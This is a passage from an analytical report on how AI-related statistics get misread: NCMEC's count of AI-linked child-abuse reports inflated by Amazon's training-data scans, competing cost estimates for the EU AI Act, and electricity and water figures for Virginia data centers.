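A loose setting makes sense for cleaning training data, because a developer loses little by discarding a million harmless pictures out of billions, while missing an abuse image could be serious. The mistake was sending the unreviewed matches to NCMEC as reports of suspected crimes.

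The 99.60 percent is Amazon's own finding, and NCMEC could not have checked it from the original reports. Amazon had some interest in a high figure, since it makes its training data look cleaner, although it also means the company sent NCMEC more than a million useless reports. In January the spokesperson said Amazon lacked the data needed to make the reports useful to investigators. By April its reviewers had gone through all of them and found web addresses for some of the confirmed images. Amazon did not explain in the letter what had changed.

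### Senator Grassley's inquiry

Amazon's letter was a reply to Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. On March 2, Grassley (2026) asked NCMEC about companies that filed poor reports, and cited the 440,419 figure alongside a description of predators using AI to alter pictures of children. He did this even though the Bloomberg story had come out a month earlier and he quoted it in the last question of the same letter.

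The checking improved after that. NCMEC replied on March 16 and published its breakdown of the 1.5 million reports at the end of the month. In a later letter to the AI company xAI, Grassley (2026) lists five days between March 27 and April 6 on which his staff asked NCMEC follow-up questions and confirmed its information. He then wrote to eight companies that had filed 81 percent of all reports in 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, none of Amazon's 1.1 million reports gave the police anything they could act on.

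Amazon answered within two weeks. It might have released the numbers anyway, since they are also in its yearly report, but the inquiry seems to have changed Amazon's practices. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, Amazon employees now review matches from the public web before reporting them, and the reports include the source address and file name. NCMEC told Grassley in August that all eight companies had improved.

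The inquiry was a limited check on the statistic. Grassley wanted better reports, and his committee never mentioned in its announcements that members of Congress, including him, had misread the earlier count. He also relied on NCMEC for both the complaints against the companies and the assessment of whether they had improved. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, replied that it was "disappointed" with how NCMEC had described its reporting.

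### What is left of the 1.5 million

NCMEC's breakdown shows how little of the total concerns AI-generated images for certain.

| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 | Did AI make the image? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million | No |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 | Not necessarily |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | over 7,000 | Yes |
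| Users who uploaded an image and typed a prompt to create abuse material | over 30,000 | They tried to |
| Users who altered abuse files with AI tools, without a prompt | over 145,000 | In part, if the tool worked |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | over 3,000 | Mostly not |
| Some link to AI, but too little information | over 133,000 | Unknown |

The rows add up to about 1.43 million, so some 70,000 reports are missing from the list.

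The row with 145,000 reports matters most and is the hardest to interpret. NCMEC describes these users as altering or manipulating abuse files. The Senate committee's summary of the same data describes them as using AI "to engage with or alter" a file, which could also cover someone who uploaded an abuse image to a chatbot and got nothing back. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* adds this row to the two above it and counts more than 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made abuse material. That description clearly fits 37,000 of them. The other 145,000 reports may well involve serious crimes against real children, since the files were abuse images before any AI tool was used on them, but they are not evidence of that many new images.

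Pfefferkorn, by contrast, underestimated the number of reports of AI-generated abuse material when she concluded in January that they were "very low-volume". She had little evidence beyond an NCMEC official's recent statement to Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". Two months later, NCMEC's breakdown listed about 330,000 AI-related reports from those companies.

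Reports from other companies also rose steeply. Amazon's AI account filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If Amazon ticked the AI box on all of them, the other companies filed about 36,000 AI-related reports that year and about 400,000 in 2025, an elevenfold increase, compared with a 22-fold increase in the total including Amazon. Some of the elevenfold increase may come from companies that started reporting or reported more. Reports of child sex trafficking, for example, jumped after a 2024 law made them compulsory. xAI alone filed over 135,000 reports of all kinds in 2025.

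Counts of images that people have reviewed are smaller and more reliable. NCMEC has labeled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated abuse material since 2023 and has identified more than 275 victims. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British nonprofit that finds abuse imagery and has it removed, confirmed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). Of these, 4,586 were still images, which made up 1 percent of all the abuse images IWF recorded that year, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

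The trend in the IWF's figures also depends on the year and format chosen. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* counts 3,443 AI videos in 2025, more than 260 times the 13 in 2024. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for the two years together, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024. If the IWF counted both years in the same way, the total rose by only 15 percent and the number of still images fell by about a third. Offenders may have moved from images to video as the tools improved, or the analysts may have searched in different places. The IWF put 65 percent of the 2025 AI videos in its most severe category, compared with 43 percent of other criminal videos. Because the IWF can count only what its analysts find, its figures are a minimum.

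There is some evidence that the problem is still growing in 2026. *Sen. Ossoff Investigating the Risks to Children from AI*, from Senator Jon Ossoff's office, gives the number of reports of AI-generated abuse material that NCMEC passed to state investigators in Georgia: 14 in 2023, 105 in 2024, 202 in 2025 and 448 in the first three months of 2026. Ossoff's office calls this a 3,100 percent increase, which understates the growth because it compares a whole year with a quarter. But NCMEC noted that several companies, including xAI, began sending more usable reports early in 2026. NCMEC can't send a report to a particular state without a location, so part of Georgia's increase may come from more complete reports.

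### Why the correction took six months

Amazon could have corrected the misreading on the day the Times asked it to comment. It had set up a separate account for reports from its AI training data, so it knew that its products had not made the reported images. The misreading hurt the company, but to correct it, Amazon would have had to announce that it was finding hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images in its training data. It had not yet established that nearly all of them were false positives.

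NCMEC could have corrected it too. It had known since at least February 2025 that the box was ambiguous. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that the new account's reports would lack usable information because the company was scanning other people's data. If so, NCMEC knew roughly what the reports were before it released any numbers for 2025. NCMEC says it learned about the false positives only in January 2026, but it did not need to know about them to say that the reports came from training data. Pfefferkorn had also pointed out, in a July 2025 talk that at least two NCMEC employees attended, that Amazon's numbers were very different from everyone else's.

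NCMEC was asking Congress for new laws at the time, and a steep rise in reports helped its case. This doesn't mean it intended to mislead anyone, and Coffren's testimony included part of the explanation. Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, which might have made a public dispute awkward. However, NCMEC officials criticized the company by name after Bloomberg contacted them.

Journalists and congressional staff could have asked what the box meant, but none had much reason to doubt the number. Republicans and Democrats both used it, and no lobby was offering a lower one. An AI company that disputed it would have seemed to be playing down child abuse. Reuter found the same imbalance behind the heroin figures.

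If the form had included a second box for material found in training data, NCMEC could have separated Amazon's reports from the rest as they arrived. In January 2026 NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that its plans for more detailed reporting were at an early stage and would take several years, and that companies would still decide how much to fill in.

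## What does an AI law cost?

One study can be used to support almost any estimate between €2.4 billion and €31 billion of what the European Union's AI Act would cost businesses from 2021 to 2025. The €31 billion figure assumes that the Act's most demanding requirements apply to every AI system, which its drafters never proposed. The €2.4 billion figure assumes that they apply to 10% of systems, which nobody had checked.

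The cost of a proposed law has to be forecast, whereas bills and abuse reports already exist when somebody counts them. The Act took effect only in August 2024, and the duties that make up most of its cost will start in December 2027 at the earliest. Nobody can therefore compare the €31 billion forecast with what companies paid, but anyone can check how each side calculated its number.

### How the 2021 study worked

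The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments amend and adopt them. Before a major proposal, the Commission normally writes an impact assessment, which estimates the proposal's costs and benefits and compares it with other options, including doing nothing. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a panel inside the Commission that works independently of the department drafting the law, reviews the draft assessment and can send it back. The Board sent back the AI Act's draft assessment in December 2020, then gave a positive second opinion, *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence*. The Board judges whether the analysis is good enough to support a decision but doesn't collect its own data, so a positive opinion doesn't mean that every figure is accurate.

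The cost figures came from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, prepared it for DG CONNECT, the European Commission department in charge of the AI Act.

The researchers started with an imaginary AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. Companies that develop high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must use suitable training data, keep records, inform users, arrange for human oversight and make the system accurate and robust. The researchers estimated how long each task takes and got 343 hours a year, or about €11,000 at €32 an hour. They added €12,800 for a fifth of a staff post, €5,000 for security testing and €500 for extra data. The total is €29,277, or 17 percent of the development cost. They left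 out fees for outside lawyers and consultants because these vary too much between companies.

To scale this up to the whole economy they used two market forecasts. One implies that the EU would spend €182 billion on AI from 2021 to 2025, and the other implies €79 billion. The researchers thought the higher one more likely. Their method amounts to a formula:

*cost = AI spending × share of systems covered × 17% × share of the work that companies do not already do as normal practice*

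The cost is €31 billion if spending is €182 billion, the Act covers every system, and nothing is deducted for work that companies already do as normal practice. If the Act covers a tenth of systems, the cost falls to €3.1 billion, and the researchers' deduction for normal practice reduces it to €2.4 billion.

### The €31 billion

In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (July 2021), Benjamin Mueller wrote that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. His employer, the Center for Data Innovation, is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose donors include large technology companies. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with 'warnings'* (2021) advised readers to look up the biographies of a think tank's board members before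 trusting its reports. ITIF's funding is a reason to check Mueller's figure, and CEPS's contract with the Commission is likewise a reason to check the lower one.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) accused the Center of misusing the study. According to CEPS, Mueller had probably multiplied the 17 percent by all AI spending, although the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, and he had made no allowance for what companies do anyway. CEPS was almost certainly right about Mueller's method, because the study's own yearly figures for full coverage, without that allowance, add up to €31.3 billion.

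Mueller answered these objections in an exchange with the Commission that Tech Monitor published. On coverage, he argued that the sectors in which the Act lists high-risk uses make up as much as 35 percent of the European economy, and that the Commission's 10 percent figure was arbitrary. The Commission replied that the Act covers particular uses within those sectors. CEPS points out, for example, that in education the proposal covered only systems that assess students or decide who gets access. The 35 percent figure is therefore too high, and even if it were right, the formula would give about €11 billion, roughly a third of Mueller's headline number.

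Mueller's criticism of the 10 percent figure was better supported. Renda and colleagues had themselves written that the actual proportion was unknown and would depend on the definition of high-risk AI. Axel Voss (2022), a German conservative member of the European Parliament, quoted this caveat when he criticized the Commission's assessment.

The two sides also disagreed about what companies would do without the law. The Commission said that companies already have to make their products robust and accurate in order to sell them. Mueller replied that this "undermines the need for the law in the first place". The Commission answered that safety and fundamental rights can't depend on companies' good will. A law that costs careful companies little may still be needed for careless ones, so Mueller's reply doesn't show that the allowance for existing work is wrong. But there is little evidence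 for the size of the allowance. Renda and colleagues assumed that the information technology industry already does half of the work, ranked other industries by how much data they use, and let them catch up over time. These assumptions reduce the estimated cost by 9 percent in 2021 and by 36 percent in 2025.

The low figure also excludes the cost of conformity assessments. Developers must complete these checks to show that a high-risk system meets the rules before they sell it. Renda and colleagues estimated this cost separately, and including it raises the five-year total at 10 percent coverage from €2.4 billion to €4.4 billion. They did not estimate the cost of delays in reaching the market. They also noted that some companies would avoid building high-risk systems, which lowers the total cost of compliance. That total does not count the value of the systems those companies would have built.

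### The bill for a small company

In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release for his report, Mueller also said that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product and lose about 40 percent of its profits. Most of the €400,000 would go on a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products.

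The €400,000 figure comes from the study, but it is the highest estimate for a company with 100 employees and no existing quality management system. Tech Monitor describes Mueller's small business as one with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. For 50 employees, Renda and colleagues give €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year, so Mueller's maximum was about a quarter too high. He also described the company as one that "deploys" a high-risk system, but the duty to have a quality management system falls on developers.

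The Commission called the €400,000 a "truly exceptional case" because most of the companies affected already had such systems under product safety law. That may be true of medical device makers but is less likely to be true of a start-up that makes hiring software. The Commission's own contractors wrote that small companies are less likely to have a system. Mueller replied that if established companies already have one, the rule protects them from newcomers.

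ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* reports that Mueller also said his figure accounts for the cost of quality management. Commission staff said their impact assessment leaves that cost out and that including it would be misleading. Mueller's statement fits the €400,000 figure but apparently not the €31 billion, which matches the study's total for the five basic duties alone.

For support, Mueller later cited research on an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. *A New Study Lays Bare the Cost of the GDPR* reports that three Oxford economists found that the law reduced the profits of exposed companies by 8.1 percent on average, and those of small information technology companies by 12.5 percent. The Commission had forecast that the GDPR would save business €2.3 billion a year. Renda and colleagues had used a consultancy's estimate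 that the GDPR cost €330 to €495 per employee, and concluded that similar costs from AI rules would not make investment substantially unprofitable. The Oxford result is an estimate for a different law, and it depends on how well the economists separated the GDPR's effect on profits from other influences, but it is a good reason not to assume that official cost forecasts are too high.

### How many systems are high-risk?

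Mueller and the Commission agreed that the most important question was, in Mueller's words, "what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk". The Commission's impact assessment estimated 5 to 15 percent, and the study's 10 percent is the midpoint of that range. Two German studies have since tried to classify real systems.

The first, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), examined 106 AI systems under the drafts that the EU institutions were then negotiating. It classified 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40 percent. The high-risk share in this sample was therefore between 18 and 58 percent, and even the lower figure is above the Commission's 15 percent.

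The second, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets* (2026), used the final law. It collected 2,451 uses of AI from the websites and product materials of 628 German start-ups. A language model classified each use, and legal experts reviewed the results. The study gave each start-up the classification of its riskiest use. It could not classify 69 start-ups. Of the other 559, 142 (25.4 percent) were high-risk, 147 had only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and 270 were low-risk.

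The Commission estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk. The Institute concludes that this range does not apply to German AI start-ups, but its own figure is the share of companies with at least one high-risk use. The start-ups had about four uses each. If every use had a 7 percent chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, about a quarter of companies with four uses would have at least one high-risk use. High-risk uses probably cluster in certain companies, such as makers of medical software, so the true share of uses is likely to be higher than 7 percent. It could be as low as 6 percent if each of the 142 high-risk companies had only one high-risk use.

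The study relied on marketing copy, which often leaves out the details that decide a classification, so the result could be off in either direction. The researchers also ignored the Act's exemption for systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, which makes their share too high. The work was part of a program, paid for by Bavaria's digital ministry, that helps companies comply with the Act, and the Institute recommends delaying the high-risk duties. A high share makes both the program and the delay look more necessary.

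The next table puts the various shares into the formula, with the same €182 billion of spending.

| Share covered | Where the share comes from | Cost over five years | After the study's allowance for normal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15% | Commission's range | €1.6–4.7 billion | €1.2–3.6 billion |
| 10% | Renda and colleagues | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion |
| 18% | appliedAI, clear cases only | €5.6 billion | €4.4 billion |
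| 25.4% | appliedAI Institute for Europe, share of start-ups | €8.0 billion | €6.1 billion |
| 35% | Mueller, share of the economy | €11 billion | €8.5 billion |
| 58% | appliedAI, with all unclear cases | €18 billion | €14 billion |
| 100% | Behind the €31 billion | €31 billion | €24 billion |

These results are only illustrative, because a share of systems can differ from a share of spending. A system that reads medical scans may cost a hundred times as much as one that sorts job applications. Renda and colleagues assumed that high-risk systems cost the same as others. If high-risk systems cost more, every row except the last is too low. The rows also mix shares of systems, companies and economic output, as participants in the debate have.

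### Why the definition decides the cost

The text of a law determines how many systems it covers, and small differences in wording or use can change whether a system is covered. The appliedAI Institute for Europe gives the example of software that predicts when machines need maintenance. It may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine, because the turbine can count as critical infrastructure. Software that plans shifts from expected customer numbers might be low-risk, but it could easily become high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees. A survey of AI companies can't establish what share of systems is high-risk until somebody decides such cases, and the Commission published its draft guidelines on them only in May 2026.

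The estimated cost also depends on how the law defines AI. In *More Than Meets The AI*, a later paper from the Center, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) argued that the proposal defined AI so broadly that it would regulate a wide range of ordinary software. Under a broader definition, more spending counts as AI spending, the first term in the formula, and more systems might be high-risk. The market forecasts of AI spending in the 2021 study differ by a factor of two, partly because analysts define AI differently.

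The estimated cost of an AI law can change sharply when its definitions change, as happened in California. In 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, proposed rules for companies that use automated systems in important decisions such as hiring and lending. In the economic assessment that California requires for major regulations, the agency estimated that the rules would cost about $834 million in the first year. The draft covered even tools that only helped a person decide. After businesses objected, the agency's board narrowed the rules in 2025 to tools that replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. The estimate fell 83 percent, to about $143 million, and the agency expected that about 90 percent of the companies originally covered would no longer be subject to the rules.

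Business groups could quote the first figure and the agency the second, and each would be accurate for its own draft. The second figure is lower mostly because some companies no longer have to do anything, not because the agency found a cheaper way to protect people. The people affected by those companies' tools lose the protection.

### The old numbers in 2026

The 2021 study is still the source of many figures in the European debate. In *The Executive Brief* (2025), DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members include 108 large corporations and 41 national associations, put the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year. A note beside the figure explains that it assumes the Act covers 10 percent of AI products, and a footnote cites the 2021 study. In that study, however, €3.3 billion is the cost to the global AI industry in 2025. The matching figure for the EU is €726 million,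 or €1.45 billion with conformity assessment. The study's summary gives only the global figure, which may explain the mistake.

By March 2026 the condition had disappeared as well. In the opinion article *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), the association's director general, writes that it "costs €3.3 billion a year to comply with the AI Act", although the high-risk duties had not begun. The €31 billion figure appears only in the headline. The article also says that compliance costs could reduce AI investment by 20 percent, close to Mueller's figure from 2021. If only 10 percent of AI is covered, a 17 percent overhead adds 1.7 percent to total AI spending, which seems unlikely to cut investment by a fifth.

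Bonefeld-Dahl asked lawmakers to move makers of machines, medical devices and radio equipment to lighter rules, and warned that a company with 50 workers in one of these industries would face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000. The lower number is rounded from €319,000, the 2021 study's maximum for a company with no quality management system. Many of the companies she was defending already have one, as the rules for medical devices require, and for them the study gives €159,000 to €202,000. The higher number is the sum of three items from a German AI Association study, and her footnote describes half of it, €300,000, as an annual operating cost. A joint industry letter that DIGITALEUROPE (2026) published the same month attributes the €319,000 to "the Commission's own analysis", but the study carries a notice that it reflects only its authors' views.

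### Counting only the savings

The Commission has been no stricter with its own numbers. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on AI, data, privacy and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) says the measures could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Only part of that concerns AI. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which contains the calculations, puts the savings from changes to the AI Act at €297 million to €433 million a year.

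Between half and three-quarters of that comes from one change, which ends companies' duty to make sure their staff know enough about AI. The Commission multiplied 222,750 companies that use AI by €1,000 each to get €223 million. The number of companies comes from official statistics, but the €1,000 is a guess. In a survey of companies that had signed up to comply with the Act early, 36 percent put the cost between zero and €10,000. The Commission reasoned that the average must be much lower, because large companies were overrepresented and many would train their staff anyway.

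Nearly all the rest, €68 million to €204 million a year, comes from delaying the high-risk duties until technical standards are ready. The Commission took its 2021 estimate of the Act's cost, €200 million to €600 million a year including checks, and assumed that a lack of standards would add 34 percent. That percentage comes from the same survey, in which 60 percent of respondents gave an expected increase and 40 percent gave no figure. The average is 34 percent only if those who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would give about 57 percent and a larger saving. The percentages also suggest that only 15 or 30 companies answered the question. The Commission lists the saving as yearly, though it would end once the standards arrived.

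*The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, points out a bigger omission. The Commission calculated what companies would save but did not subtract any new costs. For example, one amendment would end the registration of systems that developers consider exempt from the high-risk rules, saving €100 per company and €148,500 a year in total. It would also make it harder for authorities to find developers who had wrongly exempted themselves, and the Commission did not estimate that cost. The Commission also left out what companies had already spent preparing for the original deadline.

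The Commission did not write a full impact assessment, saying the amendments were targeted and technical, so the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews these assessments, had none to review. The Delors Centre replies that delaying safety rules and narrowing the definition of personal data are substantive changes, and that the Commission could at least have compared them with leaving the law unchanged. The EU Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had already reached a preliminary finding of maladministration in how the Commission prepared an earlier omnibus, which covered sustainability rules. Parliament's researchers publish briefings on the Commission's proposals, but only after negotiations on the text have begun. The AI part of the package became law in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those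 built into products.

Officials in Brussels have long counted only the costs or only the benefits of a law, and people who want fewer rules have complained about this too. Voss wrote in 2022 that the Commission's assessment of the GDPR counted what companies would save from having one set of rules across Europe, but not what they would spend to comply.

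## How do baselines change the picture of data centers and driverless cars?

Data centers are the warehouses of computers that run AI and other online services. Wholesale electricity near some American data centers cost as much as 267 percent more in 2025 than in 2020. The average price American customers paid for electricity rose 2.5 percent in 2025 after inflation. Both figures are accurate, but they differ in start year, place and kind of price, so the first makes data centers look far more harmful than the second does.

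Driverless cars raise the same problem. In February 2026 Waymo and Tesla each told a Senate committee that their software crashes several times less often than people do, but the two companies compared it with different sets of human drivers.

### From wholesale prices to household bills

The 267 percent increase reported in Bloomberg's *AI Data Centers Are Sending Power Bills Soaring* (2025) is in the wholesale price, which utilities pay to power generators. Households pay a retail price, which also covers power lines and which a utility normally sets for its whole territory. Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025) explains that Bloomberg reviewed tens of thousands of locations and that only some saw increases that large. The rise also looks bigger because it is measured from 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand and natural gas was unusually cheap. Futurism's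 *AI Data Centers Are Skyrocketing Regular People's Energy Bills* correctly calls the figure a wholesale price in the text, but a reader of the headline would take it for a household bill.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas assume that wholesale power makes up about half of a customer's bill. On that assumption, a lasting 267 percent rise in wholesale prices would add about 134 percent to the bill if the utility passed all of it on. Nationally, retail electricity prices rose almost 29 percent from 2019 to 2025 before adjusting for inflation, according to the research firm Rhodium Group, after rising only 8 percent from 2010 to 2020.

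*Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* (Storrow, 2026) reported the 2.5 percent figure, which comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026) reports that residential prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in the same year. The two figures are close, although the second sounds much worse. Inflation was a little under 3 percent, so a rise of 2.5 percent on top of it is already close to twice inflation. The national average also combines states where prices moved in opposite directions. From 2019 to 2025, prices fell in 23 states and rose in 27, after inflation.

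### What Virginia's commission found

Northern Virginia is the world's largest data center market. In 2023 the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), made up mostly of Virginia legislators, directed its research staff to review the industry's effects. Legislators were already proposing limits on data centers, and according to the property news site Bisnow, they set most of those bills aside until the study could give them a common set of facts. JLARC published *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that December.

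JLARC hired the consultancy E3 to study whether data centers pay their share of electricity costs today and how their growth would affect other customers' bills. For the first question, E3 calculated how much of the cost of generation and transmission each class of customer causes, and compared the results with the shares that Dominion Energy, the area's main utility, uses to set its rates. The two sets of shares nearly matched. Both attributed 26 percent of generation costs to the class that includes most data centers. E3 attributed 18 percent of transmission costs to that class and 53 percent to households, while Dominion attributed 16 percent and 55 percent. JLARC considered these gaps small and concluded that data centers pay their full cost of service, though both gaps favor the large customers.

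To estimate future bills, JLARC started from the $90 a month that a typical Dominion household paid for generation and transmission in 2023. It counted only increases that it attributed to data centers, in 2024 dollars. If utilities meet all the demand from the data centers that companies want to build, the household would pay $33 more a month by 2040, or $37 more if Virginia also meets the requirements of its clean energy law. If utilities meet half of that demand, the increase would be about $14. JLARC said that meeting all of the demand would be very difficult and that meeting half would be difficult.

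Critics quoted the top of the range. Virginia Conservation Network's *Addressing Data Center Energy Demand* (2026), a briefing sheet for the 2027 session, warns of "an astounding $444 per year by 2040", or $37 a month. The full range is $168 to $444 per year. Clean Virginia's *The Rising Cost of Power* (2025) also uses $444 and adds that bills could rise by $23 a month within five years, which is the top of JLARC's $6 to $23 range for 2030. Piedmont Environmental Council's *The 2025 General Assembly Again Fails to Take Meaningful Action* says that residential bills could double, while JLARC's highest estimate is a 41 percent rise in one part of the bill. A forecast that adds inflation and costs unrelated to data centers will be much higher, and JLARC says Dominion's own projections include both.

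Supporters quoted JLARC's finding about current costs. A handout on the Minnesota House website answers a question about the cost of power lines and plants with JLARC's statement that data centers are "currently paying their full cost of service". Those words are the first half of a heading in JLARC's summary. The second half qualifies them, saying that growing demand is likely to raise other customers' costs.

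Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, used the study in the same selective way. After it came out, legislators filed more than 40 data center bills for the 2025 session, and only four passed both chambers, according to DLA Piper's *Recent legislative and local actions affecting data center development in Virginia* (2025). One of them, HB 1601, would have set new requirements for local governments reviewing sites for heavy users of energy. In *Governor's Veto*, Youngkin rejected it partly because data centers support 74,000 jobs, a JLARC figure. JLARC had also said that most of the economic benefit comes from construction, and that a typical finished data center has about 50 full-time workers. Youngkin also cited Loudoun County, which gets 31 percent of its tax revenue from data centers. In JLARC's figures for five counties and cities with established data center markets, that share ranges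 from under 1 percent to Loudoun's 31 percent.

In 2026, with a new governor, the legislature went further and told the state's utility regulator to determine whether data centers pay "their fair share" of certain grid costs, according to the newsletter Development Docket (2026). E3 had answered a similar question for 2024, but that answer goes out of date as demand grows. In July, Virginia also began taxing data centers' electricity at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour (a household uses about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month), with refunds if the tax raises more than $600 million a year, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026).

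### An industry study against a critics' study

E3 returned to the subject in May 2026, this time for the Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, according to Axios' *Data center industry ramps up pushback on cost claims* (2026). The coalition paid for the study and reviewed it before publication. In *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026) conclude that there is no quantitative evidence that other customers have *historically* subsidized data centers. They cite a comparison in which Texas and Virginia had the largest growth in demand from 2019 to 2024 and some of the smallest price increases, while demand fell and prices jumped in California and New York.

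The period ends just before the year residential prices began to rise faster than inflation. Beer and colleagues acknowledge that when the Berkeley laboratory extended the comparison to 2025, the pattern held except in PJM, the regional grid that serves Virginia and all or part of 12 other states. They also attribute about half of a recent jump in PJM's capacity prices to growing demand, mainly from data centers. Capacity prices are what power plants receive for promising to be available when demand peaks.

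An earlier, narrower count comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Its 2025 brief, which Beer and colleagues summarize, lists 130 projects that connected data centers to high-voltage lines in seven PJM states in 2024, at a total cost of $4.36 billion. Utilities described only six as costing other customers nothing, so all customers may have shared the cost of the other 124. The industry can counter with an earlier E3 study, paid for by Amazon, which found that each of the company's data centers paid on average $3.4 million more than it cost to serve.

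The critics' total is easier to judge on the industry's baseline of one data center and, apparently, one year. Dividing $4.36 billion by 130 projects gives $33.5 million per project. JLARC notes that utilities recover such costs over 20 to 40 years, and they also earn a return on what they invest. Assuming a 7 percent return, each project costs customers $2.5 million to $3.2 million a year, which is most of the $3.4 million surplus.

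The surplus may still be real. The data centers pay part of the pool themselves, one project may serve several data centers, and only one of the four utilities in the Amazon study is in PJM. E3 may also have already included some connection costs in the cost of service, which a committee could check by asking E3.

Even careful studies of cause and effect can point in opposite directions. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill* (2026), from EPRI, a research institute that electric utilities largely fund, reports that doubling data center capacity lowered residential electricity prices by 3.5 percent between 2015 and 2024. EPRI predicted where data centers would go using a 1947 plan for the interstate highways, which today's electricity prices can't have influenced. Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech compared counties before and after their first data center with counties that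 had none. According to Beer and colleagues, they found that residential prices rose 3.6 percent in counties that share a utility with few others.

EPRI measured growth across whole states, while Yue and Zeng measured the arrival of a first data center, typically of only 10 megawatts. Neither result is very informative about Virginia, where data centers were already using about 5,050 megawatts, according to Prince William County's *JLARC Report Summary* (2024). Doubling that use would add about 500 times as much demand as doubling 10 megawatts. JLARC also explains that the past may be a poor guide because new customers used to arrive gradually on a grid with spare capacity. The tech trade group NetChoice nevertheless cites EPRI's result in support of a March 2026 White House pledge that data centers would not raise household bills.

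| Figure | Source | Period | Place | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up as much as 267% | Bloomberg | 2020–2025 | Worst-affected areas near data centers | Wholesale price |
| Up almost 29% | Rhodium Group | 2019–2025 | United States | Retail price, before inflation |
| Up 2.5% | Berkeley laboratory, in Storrow | 2024–2025 | United States | Retail price, after inflation |
| Among the smallest rises | Beer and colleagues | 2019–2024 | Texas and Virginia | Retail price, before inflation |
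| Down 3.5% per doubling | EPRI | 2015–2024 | States | Residential price |
| Up 3.6% | Yue and Zeng, in Beer and colleagues | 2010–2024 | Counties that share a utility with few others | Residential price |
| Up $14 to $37 a month | JLARC | 2023–2040 | Dominion customers | Part of the household bill, after inflation |

### Half a percent of the water, or a fifth

Virginia's data centers used about 2.1 billion gallons of water in 2023, which JLARC put at less than 0.5 percent of the water withdrawn in the state. JLARC also examined six local water utilities, where data centers took from 0.2 to 21 percent of the supply, not counting recycled wastewater. The statewide share doesn't reflect conditions in a town whose utility sells a fifth of its water to data centers, but the 21 percent figure isn't representative of Virginia as a whole.

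JLARC's comparison with offices also needs care. Most data center buildings used no more water than an average large office building, which uses 6.7 million gallons a year. But 11 buildings used more than 50 million gallons each, including one that used 243 million. Together the 11 used at least 743 million gallons, over a third of the industry's total, so comparing a typical building with an office misses much of the industry's water use. A comparison with Virginia's largest industrial water user favors the industry, since that user took 36.5 billion gallons, about 17 times as much as all the data centers combined.

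The industry's share of the water consumed in Virginia is probably higher than its share of the water withdrawn, because households return most of their water through the sewer, while evaporative cooling systems send much of theirs into the air. The 2.1 billion gallons also exclude the water that power plants use to make the industry's electricity.

Virginia has since adopted local evaporation as the baseline for one of its rules. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* reports that regulators must set criteria by July 2027 for "Cooling Water Scarcity Areas", where evaporation from cooling could harm other users. Data centers there will have to use cooling systems that need less water. The legislature also passed a bill that requires monthly reports of the water supplied to each data center, including recycled water (LegiList, *SB 553*,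 2026).

### Which human drivers?

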